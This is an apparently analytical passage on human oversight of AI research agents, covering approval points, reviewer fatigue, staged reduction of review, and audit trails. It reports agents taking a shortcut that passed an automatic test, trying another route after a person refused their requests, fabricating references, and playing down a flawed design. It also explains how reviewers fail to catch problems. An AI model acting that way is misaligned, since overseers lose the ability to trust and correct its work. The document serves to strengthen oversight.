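The types of failure give some idea of what each safeguard did. Zhu and colleagues assigned one main type to each failed run in the main experiment. Infeasible questions fell from 17 to 4 and identification failures from 15 to 5, and someone reviewing a question or a strategy should catch these errors. Data-processing failures stayed at one, but the fixed code may have helped indirectly by giving the model reliable numbers to write about, since mismatches between the results and the text fell from 18 to 3. Fabrications, mostly false references, fell from 21 to 3, and software could have caught many of those too.

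### When refusing to publish counts as success

If the person refused to publish a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success. They call this containment, since the system stopped a faulty result before anyone could rely on it. Of HLER's 100 runs, 35 missed the standard for identification but only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 must have missed the standard without counting as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them.

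There is a good case for counting refusals as successes, because a bad study that nobody publishes does little harm, but this favors HLER because the comparison system could not refuse. A program that rejected every study would have had a failure rate of zero. The share of runs with credible identification is a fairer comparison. It rose from 31% to 65%, which is still a large improvement, although it again reflects the combination of fixed code and human approval. The experts were not supposed to know which system had produced each run, but only HLER's records could end in a refusal, so some records revealed their source.

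At the last approval point, a person can refuse to publish a flawed study, as happened with one that HLER proposed. The study was meant to test whether a health-insurance scheme for rural China had reduced a blood marker of inflammation. It compared rural people with city dwellers before and after the scheme began, which assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. A fixed program tested this assumption and found that the groups had already been diverging before the scheme (p < 0.001). In early drafts, the model played down the problem and tried to repair it by restricting the sample. Later rounds of automatic review treated it as more serious, and the person finally refused to publish.

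The decisive test was available at the identification stage, but the study continued through several drafts. This hardly mattered, because a full HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees. A team can rely on the final approval to catch design errors only if the work before it takes little time and money.

The experiment does not show whether approval is worth a reviewer's time. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on each decision, what they looked at, or whether someone else would have decided differently. They also used only one model, and other models will fail at different rates.

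### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a person should divide a fixed amount of oversight. For each block of the research, such as identification, the person spends a share λ of their effort at an approval point for that block. They spend the rest, 1 − λ, on general oversight of the project. The best share is

**λ\* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ)**

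where log is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

- ψA is the productivity of effort at the approval point.
- ψZ is the productivity of effort spent on general oversight.
- n is the number of candidate outputs that the agent produces for the block before choosing the best.
- χ describes how much the candidates differ in quality. When χ is low, a few are much better than the rest, and when it is high, they are all similar.

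The formula comes from two assumptions. General oversight multiplies the quality of the work by e^(ψZ(1 − λ)). The burden of handling many candidates, B = χ n e^(−ψAλ), multiplies quality by e^(−B), and effort at the approval point reduces this burden. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives χ n ψA e^(−ψAλ) = ψZ. At this value of λ, a little more effort would do equal good in general oversight or at the approval point. Solving for λ gives the formula.

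Suppose χ = 2, the agent produces three candidates, and ψA and ψZ are both 4. The expression inside the logarithm is 2 × 3 × 4 / 4 = 6, and its logarithm is about 1.79. Dividing by 4 gives 0.45, so the person should spend 45% of their effort at the approval point.

Now suppose the agent produces only one candidate and ψA is 1, perhaps because the reviewer doesn't know the subject. The expression becomes 2 × 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, whose logarithm is negative. A share can't be less than zero, so the best choice is no approval point for that block. Zhu and colleagues call this full automation, and it is optimal whenever χ n ψA is no greater than ψZ.

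"Full automation" is a misleading name for λ = 0, because the person's total effort is fixed and whatever they don't spend at the approval point goes to general oversight. The formula can help decide where attention should go, but it can't justify minimal oversight.

Nobody has measured any of these parameters, and the values above are invented. The experiment switched the approval points on and off without varying the share of effort, so it did not test the formula either. Some of the model's results follow directly from its assumptions. The model assigns more approval when candidates are similar because Zhu and colleagues chose to multiply the burden by χ. One could argue instead for more approval when candidates differ widely, since the reviewer's choice matters most then.

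### Seven ways to intervene

HLER's three approval points were either all on or all off, so the experiment could not show which ones mattered. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied the number and position of approval points. Their pipeline divides a machine-learning project into 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. They ran it on ten topics in seven modes and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

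The reported acceptance rate is a share of valid papers, so it ignores topics where a mode produced no valid paper. By this measure, six targeted interventions have an acceptance rate of 87.5%, or seven of eight valid papers. The table instead gives acceptances per ten topics started, because a team that starts ten projects will care about all ten.

| Mode | Where the guidance came | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, of 10 started |
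|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, analysis and draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
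| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted intervention works better than approval at every step and better than no intervention. Its advantage over no intervention is fairly large, at seven acceptances to two. Its advantage over approval at every step is only two topics, and other results in the table suggest that this could be due to chance. Full-Auto and Post-Experiment are identical until the results are in, because neither receives guidance before then, yet Full-Auto produced valid papers on eight topics and Post-Experiment on six. Nearly all the invalid runs stopped when the system refused to draft a paper, usually because it had no usable measurements, so much of this gap probably arose before the late guidance could have any effect.

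Liu and colleagues suggest that Step-by-Step did worse because its additional approvals added noise, but this explanation is also doubtful. Every mode received the same input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all of CoPilot's guidance. At most of the other stages it received only an approval, and it is hard to see how telling a system to continue would make its paper worse.

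The number of interventions is unclear too. The paper's results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot could also pause when the system was uncertain, which might explain some of its extra interventions, but the paper does not reconcile the figures. The two sets of figures give very different estimates of the benefit per intervention.

More importantly, no people took part. According to the paper's appendices, the "human" input was a script of expert interventions prepared for particular stages. The experiment tests the value of good advice at different stages, but a real reviewer, who can get tired, misread a table or approve work in a hurry, might not have given that advice.

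Liu and colleagues also do not clearly identify who graded the papers in this comparison, though they describe an AI judge for a separate test of the experiments alone. In the one case they describe in detail, the scores come from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check, where CoPilot also received guidance. If the other scores came from there too, the system was grading its own work, and in some modes it had help doing so.

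Despite these reservations, the two half-modes are informative. Guidance only before the experiment led to three acceptances, guidance only afterwards also led to three, and guidance at both ends led to seven. Liu and colleagues give a plausible reason. Early guidance can make an experiment feasible, and on one topic it cut a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Guidance after the experiment can keep the claims within the evidence, but it can't supply evidence the experiment never produced.

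A team could also run the agent several times instead of asking a person. In a separate test without guidance, Liu and colleagues ran each topic three times and kept the highest-scoring paper. The kept papers had a mean score of 5.62, higher than in any mode except CoPilot, but only three of the ten reached the acceptance mark. Repetition is cheap at $3 to $15 a run, but it won't help much if every run has the same flaw.

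### A complete paper with nothing to compare

Topic T10 shows the value of a well-placed question. The task was to compare methods of cross-validation and find out which to prefer. Cross-validation estimates how a model will perform on new cases by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The methods can give quite different estimates when there is little data.

In Full-Auto mode, the system planned to compare eight methods. All eight had a bias and variance of exactly zero, so there was nothing to compare. The system wrote a complete paper anyway, which scored 4.0. Its check for invented numbers found no problem because the zeros were real entries in the log.

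In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted guidance to verify that the methods gave different results, check whether the slowest method would fit into the time available, and avoid reporting measurements that were not in the logs. This run produced distinguishable results for nine procedures. The paper was presented as exploratory, with its limits stated, and scored 8.0.

The guidance called for the check that the other run needed. A real reviewer looking at the design would have had to foresee the problem, but after a short trial run, anyone could have seen it in the eight rows of zeros. A good place to require approval for an expensive experiment is therefore between a small trial and the full run, when there are some results to review and most of the budget is unspent.

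A person may not have been needed to catch the fault. The pipeline's standard instructions tell the coding agent to make a trial run and look for it, and an automatic checker in the Full-Auto run flagged the identical conditions and the zero variance. The run continued because nothing required it to stop after that warning. Making the warning halt the run until someone responds would create an approval point that takes up a person's time only when there is something to decide.

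### Guiding the work as well as reviewing it

The CoPilot guidance directed the system's next steps rather than only approving or rejecting its work. *DiscoveryAgent* argues that this kind of direction should be the scientist's main role. Under minimal oversight, the scientist receives a large body of work but has played little part in it. A reviewer at the end can remove a false claim but can't add an experiment that the agent never considered. Checking would not, for example, have supplied the techniques that Min and colleagues' agents never tried.

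DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. Between rounds, the scientist can question the evidence so far, then accept, edit or replace the next hypothesis. The agent then chooses and runs the analyses by itself. An astronomer who directed 16 rounds reported that this was less tiring than approving each step. Much of the astronomer's early effort went into choosing the project's goal, in particular whether to identify nearby galaxies or estimate every galaxy's distance.

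The paper compares a steered run with an autonomous one on ProteinGym, the benchmark of protein mutations. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order of the mutations' effects matches the measured order exactly and 0 means no relation. The steered run had a median score of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run, and did better on 134 of the 217 sets of measurements.

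The scientist had steered the agent towards learning directly from measured mutation effects, while the autonomous run combined the scores of existing models. A final review could not have made that change. However, the runs also had different budgets and used different models to write the code. The steered run used Claude Opus 4.6 for most rounds, and the autonomous run used the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In the same test, a simple coding agent scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That gap was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the gap between the two runs. The paper acknowledges that steering alone may not explain the improvement.

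Better evidence comes from a study that varied how much direction people gave an agent. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked the agent to create benchmarks that would be difficult for current AI systems. Low scores are therefore good, provided that the tasks are valid. AI judges assessed whether they were. One benchmark tests whether an AI system can tell if an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism.

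Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on that benchmark when a person had described the goal in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4. With no direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98.0, but that was a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, so the comparison is rough. The detailed specifications also came with selected source material, which may account for part of the gain. Still, a one-sentence goal seems to help much less than a specific plan, so a person who approves a question without discussing the method may be giving up most of their influence.

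Li and colleagues also tested guidance during a run. After five rounds of work on a third benchmark, they split the run into two branches with the same agent, goal and sources. One branch received a person's advice, and the other continued without it. The guided branch produced the harder benchmark. A single split run is weak evidence, but a team that saves the state of its runs could repeat the test at each of its approval points to find out which ones change the outcome.

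Human guidance does not have to be frequent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long project on neural network design. People wrote the brief. When progress levelled off, they told the agent to try new structures instead of adjusting settings, and they later required it to read its full research log at the start of each session. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The project had no unguided run for comparison, but it shows that directing an agent can take little time.

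Some projects may need hardly any human approval. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a paper that its system wrote alone with one that a person helped steer. An AI judge scored them 6.5 and 7.0 out of 10, respectively, although the text reports a tie at 7.0. An autonomous draft that stalled before producing any results scored only 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that people mainly rescue the weakest runs. The comparison covers only a few papers on different topics, so this evidence is weak, but it would favour watching for stalled runs over steering every run equally.

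Steering an agent between rounds doesn't replace checking its work. A biologist used DiscoveryAgent to study genes in immune cells, and in the third round the agent had to find families of related genes. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. This mistake undermined the round's conclusion. The biologist had been choosing hypotheses, but the error was in the code and was found only in a later audit.

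Steering also conflicts with the reason for HLER's early approvals, which have reviewers commit to a method before they see the estimates. A scientist who steers between rounds sees each result before choosing the next analysis, and can drift towards whatever gives the answer they hoped for. This is acceptable while exploring, as long as the final claim is checked with a test that played no part in the steering. In the ProteinGym comparison, that test used data withheld until the research was over. Where no such data exist, someone other than the person who steered the project should decide whether to publish.

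## How much review is enough, and when it can be reduced

An approval point is useful only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The experiments with HLER and AutoResearchClaw did not measure how attentive real reviewers are, and measurements from coding suggest that they often approve things they should have stopped. A team that wants to review less therefore needs evidence about how well its reviewers catch problems, as well as evidence about its agent.

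### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias often starts as reasonable behaviour. If an agent's last 50 analyses were right, the next one probably is too, and a busy reviewer will look at it less closely. But the reviewer may then fail to notice if the agent gets worse.

Approval fatigue comes from repeated requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how users approve one request after another to keep an agent working, and stop paying close attention. Asking less often reduces the fatigue, but a reviewer who isn't fatigued can still trust the agent too much. The paper also mentions anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down, before opening the agent's plan, the comparisons they would expect.

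Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe because the user gets fatigued. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical versions of a safeguard for the same coding agent. One asks the user about five actions and the other about hundreds, nearly all routine. The user with five requests reads each one, while the user with hundreds is approving out of habit by the 300th and lets a malicious action through.

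Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't contain enough information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a scientist who approves a script called analysis.py can't tell from the name which patients it leaves out.

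### How often people stop a bad request

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

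Some of that decline may not be fatigue, since people who click quickly also reach their 50th request sooner. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for a command meant to be obviously dangerous.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections may be a matter of taste, but people evidently read the plans. This is a reason for research agents to request approval for a few substantial decisions, such as an experimental design, rather than for many single commands.

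In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large. The check would do little about the typical faults in agents' papers, though, because running the wrong statistical test does not damage the computer.

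Reviewers catch more in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40.3% of the requests that exceeded their instructions and stopped about 60%. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions did. Because catch rates can be as far apart as 14% and 60%, a team has to measure its own reviewers' rate.

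Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of changes written by human programmers in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

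The reviewers may have been right to relax, because the agents received updates during those months and nobody measured the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the drop in comments, but better code would also attract fewer comments. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long series of approvals by the same reviewer. Both precautions take little effort and make sense under either explanation.

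### Watching instead of approving

People who manually approve fewer actions may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

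Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. The study doesn't show how many mistakes these users failed to notice, so it can't establish that watching the agent is as safe as approving its actions.

Watching is also practical only for short tasks, so it doesn't suit a research agent that works through the night. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

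These measurements mostly concern coding. Claude Code is mainly a programming tool, and software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample. A scientist who approves hypotheses and designs gets fewer and more interesting requests, so they may tire less. But a programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, while a scientist may have to judge a design months before any result could expose a flaw.

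### The argument of *The Oversight Fallacy*

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that placing a person in the loop does not by itself create oversight. In their view, people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can observe its work, and have real control over it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as approval requests, and neglected to help people understand the agent's abilities and observe its work. They also warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent.

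Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on everyday tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed, then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

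Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looks at a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it won't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still show the legs alternating.

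Reading everything the agent did is rarely realistic. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart.

They therefore want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share oversight. Builders should let a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain clearly how to set limits before a run, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Organisations should secure access to records and independent review when something goes wrong. They should also give overseers the time, training and authority to stop a run, and set up review by teams and the institution as well as by individual users.

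The fly cases are convincing evidence that a correct answer can hide a bad method. The recommendations are less well supported, because Passi and Singh did not test whether following them helps people catch more errors. A team can easily try one idea from the fieldwork, which is to have the agent accompany each analysis with a plot that a specialist can check at a glance.

### Inspecting many runs at once

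Even a quick check of each run adds up when an agent produces papers faster than one person can carefully review them. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. A reviewer who spent four hours on each would need more than 664 hours.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of linked charts that help one person survey such a collection. Pal and Mueller tried them on the first 103 FARS papers, each of which came with a score and a written review from an AI reviewing service. A language model extracted the criticisms from the reviews, and the researchers checked and categorized them. The charts show which criticisms occur together, how they change over time and which research areas score badly. Another chart plots each paper's novelty against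 its score, to help a person choose what to read first.

This can reveal patterns that someone reading one paper at a time would miss. For example, complaints about weak comparisons and missing detail became less common over the series, while complaints that the tests covered too narrow a range of tasks or data appeared later. An overseer could respond by changing the instructions for all future runs instead of correcting each paper.

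There is still little evidence for AIMC. Pal and Mueller describe one case study of one system, and specialists have not formally evaluated the tool. It measures "impact" by the AI reviewer's score and novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are within the collection. The finding that low-scoring papers receive more methodological criticism is unsurprising, since the scores and the criticisms come from the same reviewing service.

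More seriously, a paper with a hidden fault could appear among the most promising, because an AI reviewer that sees only the paper can easily miss the fault, as Luo and colleagues found. AIMC is therefore better suited to deciding which papers to read first than which to skip. Pal and Mueller say that it doesn't replace expert review and suggest that later versions could include experiment logs.

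### Reducing review in three stages

A safer way to reduce review is to begin with all of it and remove some only when the record justifies it. Before the first run, the team should write down which kind of task the record covers, what counts as an error, and which files the reviewer must open. It can then move through three stages:

1. A person reviews every run before anyone uses the result.
2. The team uses results immediately, and a person reviews every run afterwards.
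3. A person reviews a random sample of runs.

The second stage is suitable only if the team can still withdraw or correct a result. Steps that could cause irreversible harm should stay in the first stage, however good the record is. In the third stage, the team should draw the sample after the runs have finished, so that nothing about a run can depend on whether someone will check it. Reviewers can also look at any run that triggers a warning, but should count those runs separately because they are not a random sample.

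The rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. Suppose each run has the same chance p of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than this, n clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

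| Clean runs reviewed | Error rate is below, if reviewers catch every error | Error rate is below, if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These figures are upper limits on the error rate. An agent with 100 clean runs may have an error rate far below 3%, but 100 runs are too few to show it. Whether 3% is good enough depends on L and c in the review inequality, p × d × L > c. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate just under 3% could produce almost 30 faulty results.

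One error in 100 runs raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, but the record is still useful. The team must not discard the earlier runs and wait for 100 new ones without an error. An agent with a constant error rate of 3% would eventually produce such a series by luck, after about 670 runs on average. The count should restart only when the agent or the work has changed, and it should then include every run since the change.

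Few agents could qualify for reduced review of whole papers. GPT-6-Astra, the best agent in *Into the Unknown*, passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers. At that rate, its chance of passing on 30 papers in a row is less than one in 10,000. Reduced review is more promising for narrower tasks, such as formatting data or checking that references exist. A team might soon check only a sample of that work while still reviewing every experimental design and conclusion.

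### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three is based on the errors that reviewers find, so a careless reviewer makes an agent look better. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean runs becomes 3/(n × d). With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, 100 clean runs would put that limit at about 22% instead of 3%.

A team can estimate d by planting known faults among the real runs, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The faults should resemble those that agents actually make, such as a number from the wrong experiment or an unannounced change of dataset. Someone must keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before anyone uses the results. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

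Without such a test, a team may not know that its review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can properly examine, and review becomes a reflex. This can start long before a failure exposes it, and until then the team's record will look excellent.

The rule also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new model version may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average, so the old record no longer applies. Nor does the record apply to a new field. An agent that has analysed 500 yeast experiments correctly may still treat measurements from the same patient as independent. Runs can also share a fault. If 100 of them use the same faulty script and the reviewer never opens it, the team still has not tested that script.

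Reviewers who check only a sample of runs take longer to notice when an agent gets worse. Suppose an agent's error rate rises to 5% and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the runs they check. If they review every run, they will find the first error after about 33 runs on average. If they review one run in ten, it will take about 333 runs, and by then about 17 results will be wrong. The right sample size therefore depends on how many faulty results the team could trace and correct.

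### A staged schedule from medicine

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

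If the physicians find no errors and would have caught any that occurred, the rule of three puts the error rate below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. But a bad reaction may appear only weeks after the prescription, so reviewing only the decision could miss it. Similarly, a flaw in research may emerge only when someone tries to repeat the experiment.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months. It also requires every party to sign any change to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol, so the company can't on its own relax the schedule. Research teams could adopt the same signature rule, since the person who most wants an agent to run faster is often the one who decides how much to check.

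An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's article *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%. Starting a new count for each class is sensible, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answers in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

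### SmartPause and careless approval

Some software reduces review automatically. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and pauses for the researcher when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and continues alone where the researcher almost always approves (Liu et al.).

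This saves attention if approval means the work was good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. SmartPause would then learn from careless approvals to stop asking for approval.

If 10% of the plans at one stage are faulty, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults will reject 8% of the plans, while a tired reviewer who catches 10% will reject 1%. SmartPause would pause less often because of the tired reviewer's 99% approval rate, even though the plans are no better. The reviewer would then see fewer plans and have fewer chances to correct the mistake. SmartPause would also be unlikely to pause when an agent is confidently wrong.

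Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately, and the scripted reviewer in their experiment could not get tired. A team that uses the feature should keep a minimum number of random pauses at every stage and adjust the threshold using confirmed errors, including planted ones, rather than approvals alone.

### What should bring full review back

A team should decide in advance which events end reduced review, because it will be tempted to explain each one away when it happens. These are the most important:

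- **The agent changes.** This includes a new model version, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions. The team should record the exact model version for each run, since a provider may update a model without the team having asked for it.
- **The work changes.** Examples are a new field, a new type of data or a new measure of success.
- **The stakes rise.** A result that was only a hint for the next computation may now decide a costly experiment or a patient's treatment.
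- **Someone finds a serious error.** The reviewers should also go back through earlier runs that could contain the same fault, including those that nobody sampled.
- **The agent oversteps a limit.** This counts even if the result is correct. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent simply tried another route.
- **The reviewers miss planted faults.** More review by the same people won't solve this. The team needs to give them more time, better information or fewer requests, or find someone who knows the subject better.
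- **The records are incomplete.** If logs or failed runs are missing, a reviewer can't tell whether a run was clean, so it should not count towards the record.

Full review need not cover every task the agent does. If only the software for making figures has changed, the team can review every figure and keep sampling the data preparation. But for a new model, the whole count should start again. The team can first run the new model on old tasks with known answers, including tasks where the previous model failed. This takes little effort and can rule out a bad update, but passing is not enough to restore the old level of trust, because the new model may fail on tasks that the previous model handled well and nobody thought to include.

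## Keeping a record that others can audit

Luo and colleagues found that a paper alone reveals few of an agent's errors, so a research team needs an audit trail. An audit trail records what the agent did, on what evidence and with whose permission. It is complete enough for someone else to check, possibly years later, when the people who ran the project have forgotten the details.

### What the record must contain

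| Item | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | What people asked for, and whether the agent changed the task |
| Versions and settings of the model and tools | Whether two runs are comparable, and which runs a faulty tool affected |
| Code, as it stood for each run | How the agent calculated the result |
| Data, with its source and version | Which cases went in, and whether they included test data |
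| Outputs, including model replies and error messages | What a step produced before anyone described it |
| Discarded attempts | How many versions the agent tried before the one in the paper |
| Approvals and refusals | Who made the decision, when, and what they had in front of them |

The record needs to include the model's replies because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next day, and its provider may withdraw it. An auditor who has only the prompt and the version number may be unable to recover the reply that led to a decision. Discarded attempts are also easy to lose, since an agent may delete them when it cleans up its folder.

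The items also need to be linked. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that some agent software logs prompts and replies but keeps them apart from the rest of the work. An auditor can then read a bad reply but can't tell which results it affected.

Ordinary software should write the record and store it where the agent can't edit it. An agent's own account of its work is useful, but it also needs to be checked.

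### Tracing one number

A test in *DiscoveryAgent* shows what tracing a number involves. The AI research system Kosmos had analysed the changing brightness of stars, which a telescope measured through up to three colour filters (g, r and i). The researchers altered Kosmos's report to give the i-band coverage as 58.7%, then asked AI auditors to compare the report with its files.

An auditor would naturally start with the dataset summary, which had only a pointer to another output in place of the coverage figure. That output gave the coverage as 44.3%. Three of the six auditors caught the change.

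This shows that the report is wrong, but not that 44.3% is right. To check that figure, an auditor needs the code, to see how it defines coverage and which stars it counts. A star might count as covered after a single observation through the i filter, or only after enough observations to draw a curve. The agents had received 29,047 stars for training and 4,150 for validation. If coverage means the share of stars with i-band data, 44.3% is about 12,900 stars in the training set or 14,700 in both sets together. With the code and the right version of the data, the auditor can repeat the count. The auditor could then check the prompts and the log of earlier attempts to see whether the agent had tried other definitions first.

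### A standard format for provenance

Following such a chain by hand is slow, and a program can follow it only if the links are in a format it can read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published such a format in 2013. It is called PROV, short for provenance, which means where something came from and how it came about.

PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a table. An activity is something that happens, such as one run of a script. An agent is a person or piece of software responsible for an activity, so the term is not limited to research agents. Standard links connect the three. In the star example, the coverage table would have a "wasGeneratedBy" link to the run of the counting script. The run would have a "used" link to the star data and a "wasAssociatedWith" link to Kosmos.

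Basic PROV has no special classes for prompts or model replies, so Souza and colleagues added them. In their extension, each call to a language model is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model to generate a reply. Each use of a tool is linked to the model calls behind it. A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool and sends the model calls through a wrapper, and the software records both automatically.

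Souza and colleagues designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a simulation predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and a language model chooses the settings. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can spoil the layers above it. If a layer looks wrong, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and reply behind the decision for that layer, trace the decision's inputs back to the sensor readings, and list the later decisions that depended on it. After finding an error, researchers could use the same kind of list to identify which results to recheck.

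The evidence for the format is still limited. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated the searches on an imitation of the printer's workflow. They did not measure whether people find more errors with these records than with ordinary logs.

PROV also can't express whether evidence supports a claim, because its links describe only how things came about. It would connect Kosmos's report to the dataset summary in the same way whether the report gave 44.3% or 58.7%. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, proposes links called "support" and "contradict" for this purpose, but a person or program still has to read both the report and the summary to know which link applies.

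### Rules for electronic laboratory records

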